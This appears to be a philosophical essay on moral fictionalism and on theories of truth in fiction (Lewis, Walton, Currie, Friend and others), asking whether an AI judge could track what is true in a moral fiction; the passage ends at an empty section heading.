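# Truth in Fiction and Whether a Moral Fiction Has Right Answers an AI Could Track

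## Moral fictionalism and what it leaves for a better judge to be better at

Moral fictionalism is the view that moral talk is, or should become, a useful fiction that people accept and act on without believing. On the usual version of the view, as summarised in *Moral fictionalism* (Nolan, 2012), many of the moral claims people ordinarily accept are false but still worth making. The view belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true.

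Moral fictionalism also changes what it could mean to be good at moral judgement. Suppose that an AI system came to judge moral questions better than people do. If fictionalists are right, there are no moral truths that it knows and people have missed, so its advantage must differ from that of a better chemist, who knows more about combustion. Perhaps it knows better what is true *in the fiction*, as one reader may know a novel better than another. Whether that idea works depends on what a moral fiction contains and how many questions it settles.

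### Why no moral claim would be true

Most fictionalists start from moral error theory, the view that moral claims are meant to state facts, but there are no such facts, so none of the claims is true. Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, introduces the idea with the Polynesian notion of *tapu*, from which English gets "taboo". As Joyce describes it, tapu involves a kind of pollution that can exist in objects, pass to people by touch, spread from them to others and come off with ritual washing. A European explorer could learn to use the word perfectly, see how well it served the islanders, and still conclude that nothing is tapu, because there is no such pollution. He could truly say that an act is tapu *for the islanders*, but not that it is tapu.

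The explorer's own notion of phlogiston, the stuff that chemists before Lavoisier thought burning bodies gave off, had the same problem. Those chemists agreed about where phlogiston was and could point at a flame to show it escaping, but their agreement did not make their statements true. The whole theory failed, and not just one claim within it, because a commitment that Joyce calls "non-negotiable" was false. He uses translation to test for such commitments. If foreigners had a word rather like "phlogiston" but denied everything the chemists said about it, we would conclude that they were talking about something else. An argument for an error theory therefore has to find a non-negotiable commitment in some way of talking and show that the commitment is false.

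In the moral case, the commitment concerns reasons. *The Second Revolution of Moral Fictionalism* (Gerritsen 2022) sets out Joyce's argument. Hypothetical reasons depend on what a person wants. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to take an umbrella, but loses that reason if they stop wanting to stay dry. Categorical reasons hold whatever the person wants. Joyce argues that having categorical reasons is part of what "moral obligation" means: theft is wrong even for a thief who doesn't care that it is. He also argues that categorical reasons do not exist, since what anyone has reason to do depends entirely on their preferences. He concludes that there are no moral obligations.

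Some critics deny that moral talk commits us to anything as strange as categorical reasons. Others accept that it does and argue that such reasons exist. Joyce points out that he can use these critics against each other, because people who defend categorical reasons usually insist that morality needs them, which is half of his case. This helps him in debate more than it supports his view, since one of the two groups could still be right.

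The label "error theory" comes from John Mackie, whose *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) opens with the claim that there are no objective values. Mackie thought that ordinary moral judgements implicitly claim to point to something "objectively prescriptive", a requirement that exists without anyone imposing it. One of his arguments starts from the variety of moral views and the persistence of moral disagreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, he thought it more likely that moral judgements reflect the ways of life people take part in than that some cultures have poorer access to a realm of moral facts.

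Philosophers usually read Mackie as denying that any moral claim is true. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, argues that this is a misreading and that Mackie denied only the *objectivity* of moral values, which he thought people make rather than discover. The evidence for this is good, since Mackie denies the existence of objective values dozens of times and never says that there are no moral values. Joyce is therefore the safer source for error theory in its present sense.

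### What to do with morality afterwards

Anyone who accepts the theory faces what philosophers call the "now what" problem, which is deciding what to do with people's many moral beliefs if none of them are true. The question is only what would serve people's own aims, since it cannot be about what they morally ought to do.

*Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem* (Jaquet 2020) sets out five answers to that problem. Abolitionists want us to stop making moral judgements, while conservationists want us to go on believing them. Fictionalists want us to replace moral belief with some attitude we take towards fiction. Revisionary expressivists would replace the belief that lying is wrong with disapproval of lying, and revisionary naturalists would replace it with a belief about some ordinary fact, such as that lying causes distress. Jaquet argues that the expressivist and naturalist answers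 are versions of abolitionism, because abolitionists never objected to disapproval or to beliefs about distress.

Joyce argues that fictionalism keeps the benefits of moral thought without requiring people to believe things they know to be false. The main benefit is self-control. People often see that keeping a promise would serve them in the long run but break it anyway for a short-term gain. The thought that they simply *must* keep it stops them from weighing the gains. Joyce holds that a make-believe "must" can have the same effect, since fictions stir real emotions and emotions move people to act.

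### Kinds of moral pretence

Fictionalists disagree about whether moral talk is already a pretence. Revolutionary fictionalists, including Joyce, say that moral claims are currently sincere assertions and that we ought to start pretending. Hermeneutic fictionalists say that we already pretend. Mark Kalderon, the chief defender of the hermeneutic view, holds that a person who calls abortion wrong expresses certain feelings and attitudes by making a claim she does not believe.

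Joyce has a simple test that counts against Kalderon's view. A storyteller who is asked in a serious tone whether she really believes in Sherlock Holmes will step out of the story and say no, but someone who has just condemned torture will generally say yes when asked whether he really believes that torture is wrong. Friend (2008) argues in *Hermeneutic Moral Fictionalism as an Anti-Realist Strategy* that error theorists accuse ordinary people of a mistake about metaphysics, where they have no special authority, while Kalderon has to accuse them of a mistake about their own minds, which is harder to believe. Kalderon replies that the fiction is hard to notice because people do have moral beliefs within the moral story, so they easily mistake what is true in the story for what is actually true. This explains how people could make such a mistake, but gives little reason to think that they have.

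Fictionalists also differ over what they are doing when they say "lying is wrong". Jaquet illustrates the difference with the television series *True Detective*. A viewer who tells a friend that the detectives Rust and Marty investigate a murder means that they do so in the series, and what she says is true. While absorbed in an episode, she may think the same words without any silent "in the series", and then she is making believe. Content fictionalism models moral talk on the conversation with the friend. Its adherents want us to assert, and believe, that *according to the fiction* lying is wrong. Jaquet attributes this version to *Moral Fictionalism versus the rest* (Nolan, Restall and West 2005). Force fictionalism models moral talk on the absorbed viewing, so that someone who says "lying is wrong" pretends to assert it but asserts nothing.

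Joyce prefers the force version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism* reports his complaint that the content version confuses telling a story with describing one. Jaquet adds that the content version gives up morality altogether, since a belief about what a fiction contains is as ordinary as a belief about distress. He may be right, but this also makes the content version convenient for comparing judges, because such beliefs can be true or false, and one person can hold more true ones than another. The comparison is still possible if Joyce's version is better. A force fictionalist who pretends to assert that lying is wrong can pause the pretense and ask whether the claim belongs to the fiction, as a viewer can pause an episode to check a plot point.

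### Acceptance without belief

In *Morality: From Error to Fiction* (2024), Joyce describes in more detail the attitude he recommends, which is acceptance without belief, or "nondoxastic acceptance". Ingram quotes the central passages in *What Should Fictionalists Say About…?*. In one of Joyce's examples, a cinemagoer never stops believing that he is sitting in a room full of strangers, but the film takes his mind off it. In another, Janet wants above all to be happy, but has noticed that people who aim at happiness all day tend to miss it. So she collects stamps, and while doing so treats stamp collecting as worthwhile for its own sake. If asked in earnest, she would admit that it is not. Joyce's fictionalist treats morality in the same way. In daily life she thinks and feels as a believer does, and hardly notices that she is not one. Her attitude is not belief because she remains disposed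 to deny, when asked in all seriousness, that there are any moral facts.

Morris (2025), in *Morality*, a review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that the pretence would move anyone to act. If a person knows in her clearer moments that nothing is really forbidden, it is hard to see why the pretence should hold when she has a strong reason to do what the fiction forbids. Morris also finds a tension in the proposal. The fictional rules should have the finality of commands that admit no questions, yet the fictionalist is supposed to know that she may revise any rule that is no longer useful. Knowing this could deprive the rules of their finality.

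In the passages that Ingram quotes, Joyce answers that a pretence need not be flimsy, and that Janet knows she has good reason to keep hers up. Ingram thinks the comparison with Janet makes fictionalism look better than it is. Stamps take Janet's mind off happiness because they have nothing to do with it, whereas moral thoughts would remind an error theorist of error theory. He likens the error theorist to a man who tries to forget his baldness by collecting hats. The objection seems fair, though the strength of the effect is an empirical matter, and neither Ingram nor Morris has evidence from people who have tried to live this way.

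Morris also questions whether morality does more good than harm, citing a 2016 study of 33 nations by Lazar Stankov and Jihyun Lee. Of the ten countries whose people put most emphasis on morality, seven had attitudes more favourable to violence than the average; of the ten that put least emphasis on it, eight had attitudes less favourable than the average. A correlation between countries cannot show that morality causes violence, but it gives some reason to question the assumption that morality is worth keeping. These doubts all concern whether the moral fiction would be useful. A fiction that motivated nobody could still have a definite content, just as a film that fails to move its audience still has a plot.

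### What a better judge could still know

The explorer among the islanders can know a great deal, or very little, about what is tapu according to their scheme, even though nothing is tapu. The phrase "according to the fiction", or *story operator*, turns a claim about the world into a claim about the content of a story, and the new claim can be true when the original is not. If error theory is right, "lying is wrong" is not true, but "according to the moral fiction, lying is wrong" may well be. A judge who gets more claims about the fiction right than other people do is better at something about which there are truths, but only if three conditions hold.

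We have to be able to say which fiction is meant. Gerritsen observes that moral believers disagree, so fictionalists have endlessly many moral fictions to choose from and cannot choose by asking which is true. How they should choose is itself disputed. Until somebody settles that dispute, two judges who work from different fictions are like two viewers who have watched different series, and neither can correct the other.

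The fiction also needs a rule that extends what people have put into it to cases nobody has thought about. Suppose one of the explorer's sailors brushes against a polluted object in the dark, unseen. No islander has any opinion about whether he is polluted, but if pollution passes by touch, then according to the scheme he is polluted until he washes. Recognising this requires grasping the rule, because a memorised list of forbidden acts would not cover it. Moral fictions need such a rule even more. Joyce's outline of the moral framework contains some very general claims, such as that there are obligations, and a few fixed points, such as that torturing babies to pass the time is wrong. It does not state whether it is wrong to lie to a murderer at the door who asks where his victim is hiding.

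A judge *tracks* a moral fiction when it gives its verdicts because they are true in the fiction, in new cases as well as familiar ones. An AI system that had absorbed the usual verdicts on theft and promise-breaking would match the fiction in many cases, but it might not be tracking it. Cases like the sailor's would show whether it was.

Finally, the rule has to determine an answer. Suppose the sailor was wearing thick gloves, and the islanders have never seen gloves. Perhaps nothing in their scheme determines whether touching through a glove counts as touching. The fiction is then *silent*, meaning it makes neither "the sailor is polluted" nor "the sailor is not polluted" true, and a cleverer judge would have no answer to find.

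Silence matters most in *hard cases*, the moral questions on which informed people who share a morality still disagree, because people would most like a better judge to answer these. According to Friend, Kalderon believes that reasons can run out between two fully informed and fully rational people. His example is Hilary Putnam's remark about a long dispute with Robert Nozick, that each had the highest regard for the other's mind and something close to contempt for certain of the other's emotions and judgements. Friend answers that each may just think the other cannot see the force of the reasons.

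A fictionalist can accept either account. If Putnam and Nozick share a moral fiction, it may leave the point open, in which case neither has missed anything, or it may settle the point, in which case one of them has misread it. (If they do not share a fiction, theirs is not a hard case in this sense.) Their disagreement alone does not show which account is right, just as a disagreement between two readers does not show that a novel leaves the matter open.

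## How a story makes more true than it says

Under the islanders' scheme, the sailor who brushes against a polluted object in the dark is polluted, although no islander has ever considered his case. Things can also be true in a novel without being written down. Arthur Conan Doyle never wrote that Sherlock Holmes has two nostrils, but this is true in the stories, and a reader who insisted that the question was open would have misunderstood them.

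A story's *explicit* truths are the ones it states, and its *implicit* truths, such as the two nostrils, are the rest. A *rule of generation* takes us from the explicit truths to the implicit ones. Readers infer implicit truths constantly, but philosophers still disagree about what the rule is. The rule matters a good deal for a moral fiction, since nearly all of its verdicts would be implicit.

Readers also can't believe every sentence on the page. Humbert Humbert, who narrates *Lolita*, insists that the girl was willing, but it is true in the novel that she was not. Readers work such things out without much effort. Friend's *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds* describes experiments in which people read about Tom, who steals money from the shop where his friend Joe works and later learns that Joe has lost his job over the missing money. People then read a sentence about Tom's guilt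 faster than one about his pride. In another experiment, people only had to pronounce a printed word after the story, and they were slower when the word did not fit Tom's feelings. They had evidently concluded that he felt guilty before anyone mentioned it.

### Lewis's three analyses

Most of the later debate starts from David Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978), which uses possible worlds to explain the story operator, "in the Holmes stories". A possible world is a complete way things could have been, down to the number of hairs on every head. Something is true in a story if it is true at the right worlds, and the difficulty is to say which worlds those are.

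Lewis was not satisfied with the obvious view that we can find what is true in a story by looking at the worlds where its plot takes place. García-Carpintero explains in *Truth in Fiction Reprised* that we may already need to know what is true in the story to extract its plot from the text, and this is what the theory should tell us. Lewis took a second problem from Saul Kripke. Suppose that, by coincidence, a real Victorian detective did everything that Doyle described, and Doyle never heard of him. The plot then takes place in the actual world, but Doyle's name "Holmes" still does not refer to that man.

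Lewis avoided this problem by considering how the story is told. A storyteller pretends to report things he knows, as Doyle pretended to be Dr Watson publishing his memoirs. The worlds to consider are therefore those where the same story is "told as known fact". Our world cannot be one of them, even if a real detective did everything Holmes does, because Doyle was making the story up.

Let *f* be a story and φ any claim. An *f*-world is a world where somebody tells *f* as known fact. Lewis's three analyses are as follows.

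- Analysis 0: "In *f*, φ" is true if and only if φ holds at every *f*-world.
- Analysis 1: "In *f*, φ" is true if and only if some *f*-world where φ holds differs less from the actual world, on balance, than every *f*-world where φ fails.
- Analysis 2: "In *f*, φ" is true if and only if, for each belief world *w* of the community in which *f* originated, some *f*-world where φ holds differs less from *w*, on balance, than every *f*-world where φ fails.

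(Analyses 1 and 2 need at least one *f*-world to work with, and Lewis dealt separately with stories that are impossible.)

Under Analysis 0, a claim is true in a story only if the telling guarantees it. The stories do not make it true that Holmes has two nostrils, because there are possible worlds where Watson truthfully reports the cases of a friend with three and never mentions it. Lewis offered this analysis to people who object to reading anything into a story that is not explicitly there, though hardly anyone reads that way.

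Under Analysis 1, what is true in a story is what would have been true if somebody had told the story as known fact. Doyle gives Holmes an address in Baker Street, but never mentions that Paddington Station is nearer to it than Waterloo Station. In some worlds, somebody tells the stories as known fact in a London where Waterloo is nearer. Those worlds differ from ours more than the stories require, so worlds with the real map of London are closer to ours, and it is true in the stories that Holmes lives nearer to Paddington. By the same reasoning, Holmes has two nostrils in the stories. Worlds that differ only in Holmes's blood type are equally close to ours, so he has no particular blood type in the stories.

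Analysis 1 brings in facts that don't seem to belong in the story. If purple gnomes turned out to live in odd corners of the actual world, it would imply that they live in Holmes's world too, and Lewis thought it clear that they would not. In "The Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a Russell's viper killed the victim after coming down a bell rope. Real Russell's vipers cannot climb ropes, so if we hold the zoology fixed, Holmes got the case wrong.

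Analysis 2 replaces the real world with what people openly believed. A belief counts if everyone in the community holds it, everyone believes that everyone else holds it, and so on. A *belief world* is a world where all the shared beliefs are true. There are many belief worlds, because shared beliefs leave a lot open, and the comparison must favor φ whichever one it starts from. Analysis 2 doesn't add secret gnomes to a Victorian story, because Victorians did not believe in them.

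### The cause of Katerina Ivanovna's illness

The two analyses give the same answer to most questions about Holmes, because Victorians were right about such things as how many nostrils people have and where the railway stations were. The analyses can give different answers when the author's community was ignorant or mistaken. Katerina Ivanovna, in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, has consumption. The novel came out in 1866, but Robert Koch did not identify the bacterium that causes the disease, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, until 1882. The analyses therefore disagree about whether it is true in the novel that this bacterium is making her ill.

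On Analysis 1, it is true in Dostoevsky's story that a bacterium causes consumption. Nothing he wrote conflicts with this. A world where somebody tells his story as known fact but the disease has another cause would differ from ours more than the story requires, so the closest worlds contain the bacterium.

Analysis 2 gives a different result. Russians in the 1860s did not openly share a belief in the bacterium, so consumption comes from a bacterium in some of their belief worlds and from bad air, say, in others. The closest worlds of the novel to a bad-air world are also bad-air worlds. The bacterium therefore fails to win from every starting point, and it is not true in the novel that it causes her illness. (Had everyone in Dostoevsky's Russia openly agreed on bad air, bad air would be the cause in the novel.)

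In *Fictional truth*, Franzén (2021) takes the case to support using real-world facts to decide what is true in the story. He asks whether modern medicine could have treated her, and expects everyone to say yes. That answer makes sense only if she has the disease that modern medicine treats. If Franzén is right, a doctor today knows something about the novel that its author did not. A defender of Analysis 2 might reply that the first readers believed she had the same illness as the consumptives they knew, whatever that illness turned out to be. This would make the bacterium part of the story, but only by letting the real world determine which disease their shared belief was about.

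What the author's community doesn't know seems to matter little here, but its mistaken beliefs can matter much more, as Kendall Walton showed with a story about sailors.

### Walton's two principles and his doubt

In *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), Walton restated the two approaches without referring to a storyteller or possible worlds. Suppose p₁, …, pₙ are the primary truths of a fiction, the ones from which the others follow. Under the *reality principle*, q is true in the fiction if and only if q would be the case if p₁, …, pₙ were the case. Under the *mutual belief principle*, q is true in the fiction if and only if the artist's community openly shares the belief that q would be the case if p₁, …, pₙ were the case.

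Walton also understood "true in the fiction" differently. He thought it describes what a work prescribes that we imagine, and he denied that this is any kind of truth. Rouille argues in *Disagreeing about fiction* that this view is incompatible with Lewis's. The dispute makes little difference for comparing readers, since a reader can also be right or wrong about what a work prescribes.

In Walton's example, everyone in some culture believes that the earth is flat and that ships which sail too far out fall off. A storyteller makes up a yarn about bold mariners who sail far out to sea. He does not mention the shape of the earth, because his listeners take it for granted. By the reality principle, the earth in the yarn is round, so the mariners are in no danger of falling off and the adventure is spoiled. The mutual belief principle instead makes the earth in the yarn flat, as the storyteller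 and his listeners believe it to be, so the mariners are in danger.

It also keeps beliefs that nobody should want in a story. *A Pragmatic Framework for Truth in Fiction* (Bonomi and Zucchi 2003) imagines a novelist in Nazi Germany who gives a small part to a Jewish composer and expresses no racist views about him or anybody else. If nearly everyone in the country openly held racist beliefs about Jews, the rule would make it true in the novel that the composer belongs to an inferior race. That cannot be right, because the racism of an author's neighbours does not make the novel racist. The objection applies equally to Analysis 2. It is probably the most serious objection to any of these rules, because the novelist did nothing to bring the belief into the book.

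Other cases are a problem for both principles. Near the end of Conrad's *The Secret Agent*, a newspaper headline reports that a lady passenger has killed herself by jumping from a cross-Channel boat. Readers understand that the passenger was Mrs Verloc, who had killed her husband and feared the gallows. Yet if the stated events had really happened, the headline could easily have been about someone else, and Conrad's contemporaries would have thought so too. According to Friend, Walton concluded that our practice of interpretation is too unsystematic for us to state it in a single rule.

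In *Elusive Fictional Truth*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2022) offer another case that both principles miss. Harry Potter does not have false teeth. Everyone knows that most boys have their own teeth but a few don't, so the two principles make it true in the books that boys *typically* have their own teeth, which doesn't establish whether Harry does. They propose that he has his own teeth by default, because readers may properly ignore the possibility that he doesn't. The default can lapse if somebody raises that possibility and points out that no sentence in the books excludes it.

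This explains the teeth well, but it has the drawback that asking a question about a story could change the answer. Two readers who disagreed about Harry's teeth might then both be right, each in a different conversation. The proposal would at least give some system to the practice that Walton thought unsystematic, although the system would lie in how people talk about stories.

### The mind of an author

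Gregory Currie argued in *Fictional Truth* (1986) that Lewis had started from the wrong model, because truth in a story is more like belief than like truth. Someone can believe that the governess in Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* is either mad or seeing ghosts without believing either one in particular. People don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and someone with contradictory beliefs doesn't therefore believe everything. Stories seem to share all these features. Lewis can easily account for the first, since the governess may be mad in some of the story's worlds and seeing ghosts in others, but he has to give contradictions special treatment.

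Currie therefore defined truth in fiction in terms of belief. His definition uses a hypothetical reader who mistakes the story for an honest report. She knows the text and what people in the author's community commonly believed. P is true in the story if and only if it would be reasonable for her to infer that the author believed P. Real readers only make believe that the story is a report, but Currie holds that they draw the same inferences within the make-believe.

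The definition handles the snake well. Doyle would have told us if he had thought Holmes was wrong about it, so the reader infers that Doyle believed such vipers can climb ropes, and in the story they can. The definition also handles a case Lewis had found difficult, the street singer who performs "Mack the Knife" in *The Threepenny Opera*. The singer betrays nobody, but every character Brecht tests proves treacherous. Real people are not so treacherous, and people in Weimar Germany did not openly believe that they were. The imagined reader can still infer that Brecht thought everyone in this community was treacherous, including the singer.

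A third case is Scrulch, a dragon whom Lewis invented. The storyteller gives him the other usual features of a storybook dragon but never mentions fire. Currie's reader infers that the storyteller believes Scrulch to be a dragon and shares the common belief that dragons, if there were any, would breathe fire. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, reaches the same result by treating the audience as make-believe students of history who combine several sources. Scrulch breathes fire in the closest worlds where all the tales we have heard about dragons are honest history. García-Carpintero thinks that Lewis's account can meet the standard objections if we develop it this way.

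In a 1993 paper, Alex Byrne objected to Currie that beliefs are too few to supply all the details of a fictional world. Friend makes the same objection to rules that rely on a community's beliefs. A reader of Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall* who wants to understand a passing reference to some Tudor event looks up what happened, because the public's beliefs about it would be little help. Katerina Ivanovna's illness is a counterexample of this sort, since no sensible reader would infer that Dostoevsky believed in a bacterium that nobody had yet discovered. Currie himself admits another problem. If a story ends with the destruction of all life in the universe, his account seems to require the reader to infer that the author believes himself dead.

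On Byrne's own account, what is true in a story is what a reader would conclude that the author intended readers to imagine. This avoids the problem of the dead author, because a living person can invite us to imagine that everyone is dead, but it still does not make the bacterium part of the story. Friend adds that no plausible Voltaire could have intended anything about earthquakes after his own time, although the later and worse ones may bear on the argument of *Candide*, which uses the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 against the idea that this is the best of all possible worlds. This example is weaker than the illness, because later earthquakes could bear on whether Voltaire was right without being part of his story.

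These accounts use an author whom the reader reconstructs from public evidence, so the real author's private plans do not count. If Doyle's letters revealed that he had always meant to unmask Holmes as a Martian changeling but never wrote that story, Currie would still deny that Holmes is a Martian in the stories we have. Kathleen Stock defends the opposite view, which she calls extreme intentionalism. As Rouille explains it, certain intentions of the real author are both necessary and sufficient for something to be true in a story. Bonomi and Zucchi take a middle course, combining what readers presume the author believed with the conventions of the fiction and a presumption that the narrator is reliable unless the text shows otherwise.

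### Two defences of the real world

Some recent philosophers think that others were too quick to stop using the real world as a guide to what is true in a story. Friend gives up the reality principle but keeps what she calls the Reality Assumption, that everything actually true is also true in the story unless the work excludes it. She offers this as material from which readers draw conclusions, not as a rule for generating truths in the story, and it leaves open how readers draw those conclusions.

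*The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* shows why she wants the distinction. In the novel, mice built the earth as a supercomputer. If that had really happened, so much else would be different that we could hardly guess how Arthur Dent would feel when he learned of it. Under the reality principle, we fill in the story with what *would* be true in those circumstances, which leaves his psychology in doubt. Readers aren't in doubt, because they drop the facts about planets that the novel contradicts and keep the facts about people.

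Friend cites an experiment in which Deena Weisberg and Joshua Goodstein gave people three stories, from wholly realistic to very unrealistic, and asked which unstated facts held in each. In the realistic story, people accepted about three quarters of the mathematical and scientific facts. In the other two, they accepted the mathematical facts at the same rate but only around half of the scientific ones. A further study used *Einstein's Dreams*, a novel in which time runs backwards or in circles. Most readers were accurate about inferences that fitted ordinary time, but only those with literary training had any success with inferences that depended on the novel's unusual versions of time.

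The results support Friend's claim that readers start from the real world, but give less support to the claim that *every* real-world fact carries over into the story. Readers left out about a quarter of the mathematical and scientific facts even when the story was realistic, and left out more of the scientific ones as the stories became less realistic. Friend could attribute this to error or to the oddity of the questions, but the figures also fit the view that readers import only some kinds of fact.

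Critics also object that Friend's view makes irrelevant facts true in fiction, such as that in *Candide* the Higgs boson gives particles their mass. She answers that it would be just as strange to report this as part of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, yet nobody doubts that Gibbon's Romans obeyed the laws of physics. We leave such facts out of our reports because they are of no interest. This is a good answer for physics, but it is harder to accept that the exact number of hairs on Emma Hamilton's head is a truth in every novel that doesn't mention her. Friend reasonably asks why anyone would deny it.

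Franzén defends the reality principle itself, mainly by enlarging what goes into it. He argues that the primary truths include everything the author *communicates*, and people regularly communicate more than they state. If somebody told Mrs Verloc's story as a true report and ended with the headline, we would take him to mean that the dead passenger was Mrs Verloc, since he would otherwise have no reason to mention it. The teller of the mariners' yarn likewise implies that the earth is flat. These implied facts now count as primary truths, so the principle no longer gets the two cases wrong.

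Franzén treats *The Turn of the Screw* similarly. Critics had objected that the reality principle implies the governess is mad, because in reality there are deluded people and no ghosts. Franzén thinks whether she is mad depends on which primary truths we start from. If we take her reports at face value, there are ghosts. If we start only from the fact that she made the reports, she is probably ill. He suspects that neither starting point is the correct one.

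He also answers the complaint that the principle would make everything in later history true in every story, so that Hillary and Tenzing would climb Everest in "Goldilocks and the Three Bears". When we ask what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, we hold the past fixed, but not the fact that no nuclear war took place, and work out what would have followed under laws like ours. Similarly, if we suppose there had been talking bears, we have no reason to think the history of mountaineering would have gone as it did.

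On this defence, what the principle makes true in a story depends largely on how we have already interpreted it. Readers who disagree about what James communicated will get different answers from the same principle, and they can't use it to settle who is right. Franzén even allows that, if genre conventions do help to decide what is true in a story, we can add them to the primary truths. If counterexamples can be absorbed this way, the principle may become impossible to refute. We still need it, though, for truths the author did not communicate, such as the distance to Paddington in Doyle's stories or facts about bacteria in Dostoevsky's.

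One of Currie's cases is still awkward for the reality principle. In it, the prime minister William Gladstone appears briefly in a Victorian novel that is complacent about the morals of its day. If historians later showed that the real Gladstone was a moral monster in private, nothing the novelist wrote about him would conflict with their discovery, so by the reality principle he would be a monster in the novel too. Franzén could say that the book's tone communicates that public men are decent, but a novelist who never thought about the matter probably didn't communicate anything about it.

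### Nothing but the text

William D’Alessandro, in *Explicitism about Truth in Fiction*, rejects all these rules, because he thinks that there are no implicit truths for them to generate. On his view, which he calls explicitism, whatever is true in a story is among its explicit statements or follows from them. (Not every explicit statement is true in the story, since narrators can lie.)

D'Alessandro's argument is about sequels. In *The Hobbit*, Bilbo Baggins finds a ring that makes him invisible, and Tolkien tells us little about where it came from. Once Tolkien had written *The Lord of the Rings*, it was true in *The Hobbit* that Bilbo had found the One Ring. So a later book can settle what is true in an earlier one. D'Alessandro thinks it could settle anything the earlier book left unstated, however bizarre. On his view, if Tolstoy had written a sequel to *War and Peace* revealing that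 conspirators from the Andromeda galaxy arranged the marriage of Pierre and Natasha, that would have been true in *War and Peace* too.

Doyle could likewise have given Holmes a third nostril in one last story. Readers would have found this silly but not contradictory. It would have contradicted the earlier stories if they had already made it true that Holmes has no third nostril, so D'Alessandro concludes that they had not.

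D'Alessandro agrees that a reader who refuses to imagine Holmes with two nostrils is making a mistake. Authors cannot write everything down, so readers cooperate by supplying what the author probably had in mind. But authors also like to encourage an assumption and then overturn it, so D'Alessandro distinguishes what it is reasonable to imagine from what is true in the story. Rouille replies that the disagreement is now mostly verbal, since what D'Alessandro calls reasonable to imagine is what everyone else calls true in the fiction. He adds that a reader who sees through Humbert rejects his claim that Lolita was willing and also concludes that she was not, which Humbert does not state.

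The argument from sequels also proves more than D'Alessandro intended. A sequel could reveal that the first book's narrator had been hallucinating, so explicit statements are no safer than implicit ones. He admits that he has no answer to this and leans towards accepting what he calls nihilism, the view that no story makes anything true except perhaps truths of logic.

It seems that something can be true in a story now even if a sequel could have made it false, just as a law is in force today even if parliament could repeal it tomorrow. Bourne and Caddick Bourne give the example of the first *Star Wars* film, which on its own seems to make it true that Luke Skywalker's father is a dead hero. The next film overrode this by revealing that his father is Darth Vader. D'Alessandro already accepts that Tolkien's later books added truths to *The Hobbit*, so he needs a reason to think that a later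 book can add truths to an earlier one but cannot take any away.

### What each rule takes as input

The rules differ above all in what a reader has to consult besides the text. The table applies each of them to Katerina Ivanovna.

| Rule | What it takes as input | What causes her illness in the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitism | The text | Nothing in particular |
| Analysis 0 | The text, told as known fact | Nothing in particular |
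| Analysis 1, the reality principle and the Reality Assumption | The text and the real world | The bacterium |
| Analysis 2 and the mutual belief principle | The text and the beliefs that the author's community openly shared | Whatever the community agreed on, if anything |
| Currie's and Byrne's accounts | The text, shared beliefs and the mind of an author whom the reader reconstructs | Whatever Dostoevsky seems to have believed, or wanted readers to imagine, if anything |

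The knowledge a good reader needs therefore depends on which rule is right. If Analysis 1 is right, a bacteriologist can correct Dostoevsky about his own novel. If Analysis 2 is right, the reader instead needs a historian's knowledge of what Russians in the 1860s believed about consumption. Currie's reader needs that knowledge too, and a good sense of what a particular person is likely to have thought.

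## Which moral story, and who chooses it

Every rule of generation starts from a story's explicit truths. A doctor and a historian who disagree about the cause of Katerina Ivanovna's illness can both look up what Dostoevsky wrote. Morality has no author and no text to consult, so somebody has to decide what a moral fiction's explicit truths are before anyone can apply such a rule to it.

A fictionalist therefore has to decide which moral fiction to adopt and work out what is true in it. A theatre company does both when it picks a play to suit its audience and budget and then studies the script. A person can also do one without the other. Oddie and Demetriou (2007), in *The Fictionalist’s Attitude Problem*, point out that a nihilist may well believe that lying is wrong according to the moral fiction, yet not accept that lying is wrong. Such a nihilist knows something that is true in the fiction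 but has not adopted it. Someone else might adopt a fiction on good advice before knowing most of what is in it.

Fictionalists usually say, as Joyce and Nolan and colleagues do, that we should choose the most useful fiction. But how useful a fiction is depends on people's aims, which differ. Nolan mentions two possible benefits of a moral fiction, settling conflicts peacefully and helping people resist harmful temptations. These could favour different fictions, because a fiction that settles conflicts has to be shared, whereas someone trying to stop drinking could use a private one. Much of the disagreement about which fiction to adopt is about whose aims it should serve.

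### Keeping roughly the morality we have

In *The Myth of Morality*, Joyce proposes that error theorists accept his outline of the moral framework, which has a handful of general claims and fixed points. The outline is quick to learn but gives very little guidance. One of the general claims is that wrongdoers deserve punishment. A judge who knows this still doesn't know who the wrongdoers are or how much punishment they deserve.

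Gerritsen objects that Joyce is not entitled to leave so much open. If usefulness is the reason to have a moral fiction, it is also a reason to prefer some fictions to others, so it should determine which specific rules we adopt. Joyce also seems to rely on more content than he officially includes. He describes a woman who grows up thinking of actions as right and wrong, becomes an error theorist, and happily keeps thinking that way out of habit. Her fiction evidently contains whatever moral views she was brought up with.

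Morris reports that, in his 2024 book, Joyce says informed error theorists would keep only the parts of morality that have good results. This would make the fiction's content more definite, but we couldn't know that content without knowing which parts of morality do good. Morris thinks this requires empirical research that hardly anyone has done. The fiction would also change as the research came in, so someone who had learned an earlier version could be wrong about the current one.

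Nolan and colleagues suggest staying close to the moral theories that people already use, because this would be easier than making up a new fiction. Their proposal supplies far more explicit content than Joyce's, because people already have detailed views about promises, debts, theft, and what children owe their parents. A researcher could find out most of these views by asking them.

People disagree about morality, so a fiction that included everything anyone now believes would contradict itself. In it, the death penalty would be both just and murder. Somebody would have to decide which beliefs to keep, but the advice to stay close to existing morality gives no guidance where existing morality is divided, so the proposal helps least with hard cases.

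Gerritsen accepts that existing beliefs limit what a moral fiction could contain. Avoiding tax might serve a person's interests very well, but hardly anyone could come to feel it as a moral duty, and a rule that nobody can feel bound by is useless. Still, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the morality we inherited were already the most useful one. Joyce recommends fictionalism as the *best* policy for an error theorist, so Gerritsen thinks Joyce can't settle for a fiction that is just good enough. A fictionalist could reply that it is rational to stop looking once a policy is good enough. Gerritsen doubts that this fits the view that all our reasons come from our preferences, since a better fiction would satisfy more of those preferences.

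### Jaquet's utilitarian fiction

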